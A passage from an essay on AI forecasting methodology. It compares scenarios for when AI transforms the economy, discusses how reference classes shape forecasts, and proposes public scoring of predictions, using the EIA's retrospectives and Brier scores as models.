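| Fast AI research, mostly short delays | 60% | 80% | 80% | 2030 |
| Institutions set the pace | 2% | 23% | 45% | 2046 |

Faster AI research alone moves the 50% date by only about a year. Faster research matters much more if superhuman AI can also shorten the later steps, for example by designing factories, finding customers and running companies itself. Kapoor's group and the AI Futures Project could both be right about how quickly AI research will speed up and still differ by 16 years in their forecasts for the economy.

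### When reference classes disagree

The choice of reference classes may simply reflect the forecaster's opinion. Someone who expects fast progress can cite recent benchmarks and solar panels, while someone who expects delay can cite fusion, reactors and driverless cars. Using a different class for each step of the forecast reduces this problem, because benchmark scores are poor evidence about permits, and vice versa.

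AI reliability could improve as quickly as test scores have, or as slowly as driverless cars did. A forecaster who can't justify choosing one of these reference classes over the other should give both some weight, which will produce a wide range. The gap between 2030 and 2046 mostly reflects disagreement about which past cases AI will resemble.

### Scoring the forecast in public

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) regularly publishes a Retrospective that compares the main projections in its energy outlooks, back to the 1994 edition, with what happened. It covers prices, production, consumption and emissions. For each quantity, the Retrospective gives the average error and how often the agency's projection was too high. It shows, for example, that the agency has projected energy use much more accurately than fuel prices.

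AI forecasters should copy the U.S. Energy Information Administration's (EIA) habit of checking much the same list of projections each time it reviews its past forecasts. The AI Futures Project didn't do this when it regraded *AI 2027*. But the EIA's main projections are single figures that assume existing laws stay in place, so nobody can use them to check whether its probabilities are calibrated.

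The time-horizon forecast can first be tested in November 2027. A result near 270 hours would favour the 3.6-month rate over the seven-month rate, which predicts 90 hours. That threefold difference exceeds the likely measurement error, but the difference between 270 and 175 hours doesn't.

Forecasters can then use a Brier score to grade the 45% chance of a 2,000-hour horizon by the end of 2028. The penalty will be 0.30 if a model reaches that horizon and 0.20 if none does. A 90% forecast would get 0.01 or 0.81. The economic forecast will take longer to score, so forecasters should also publish odds for earlier signs, such as the first model to meet Epoch AI's employee standard on most of its tasks.
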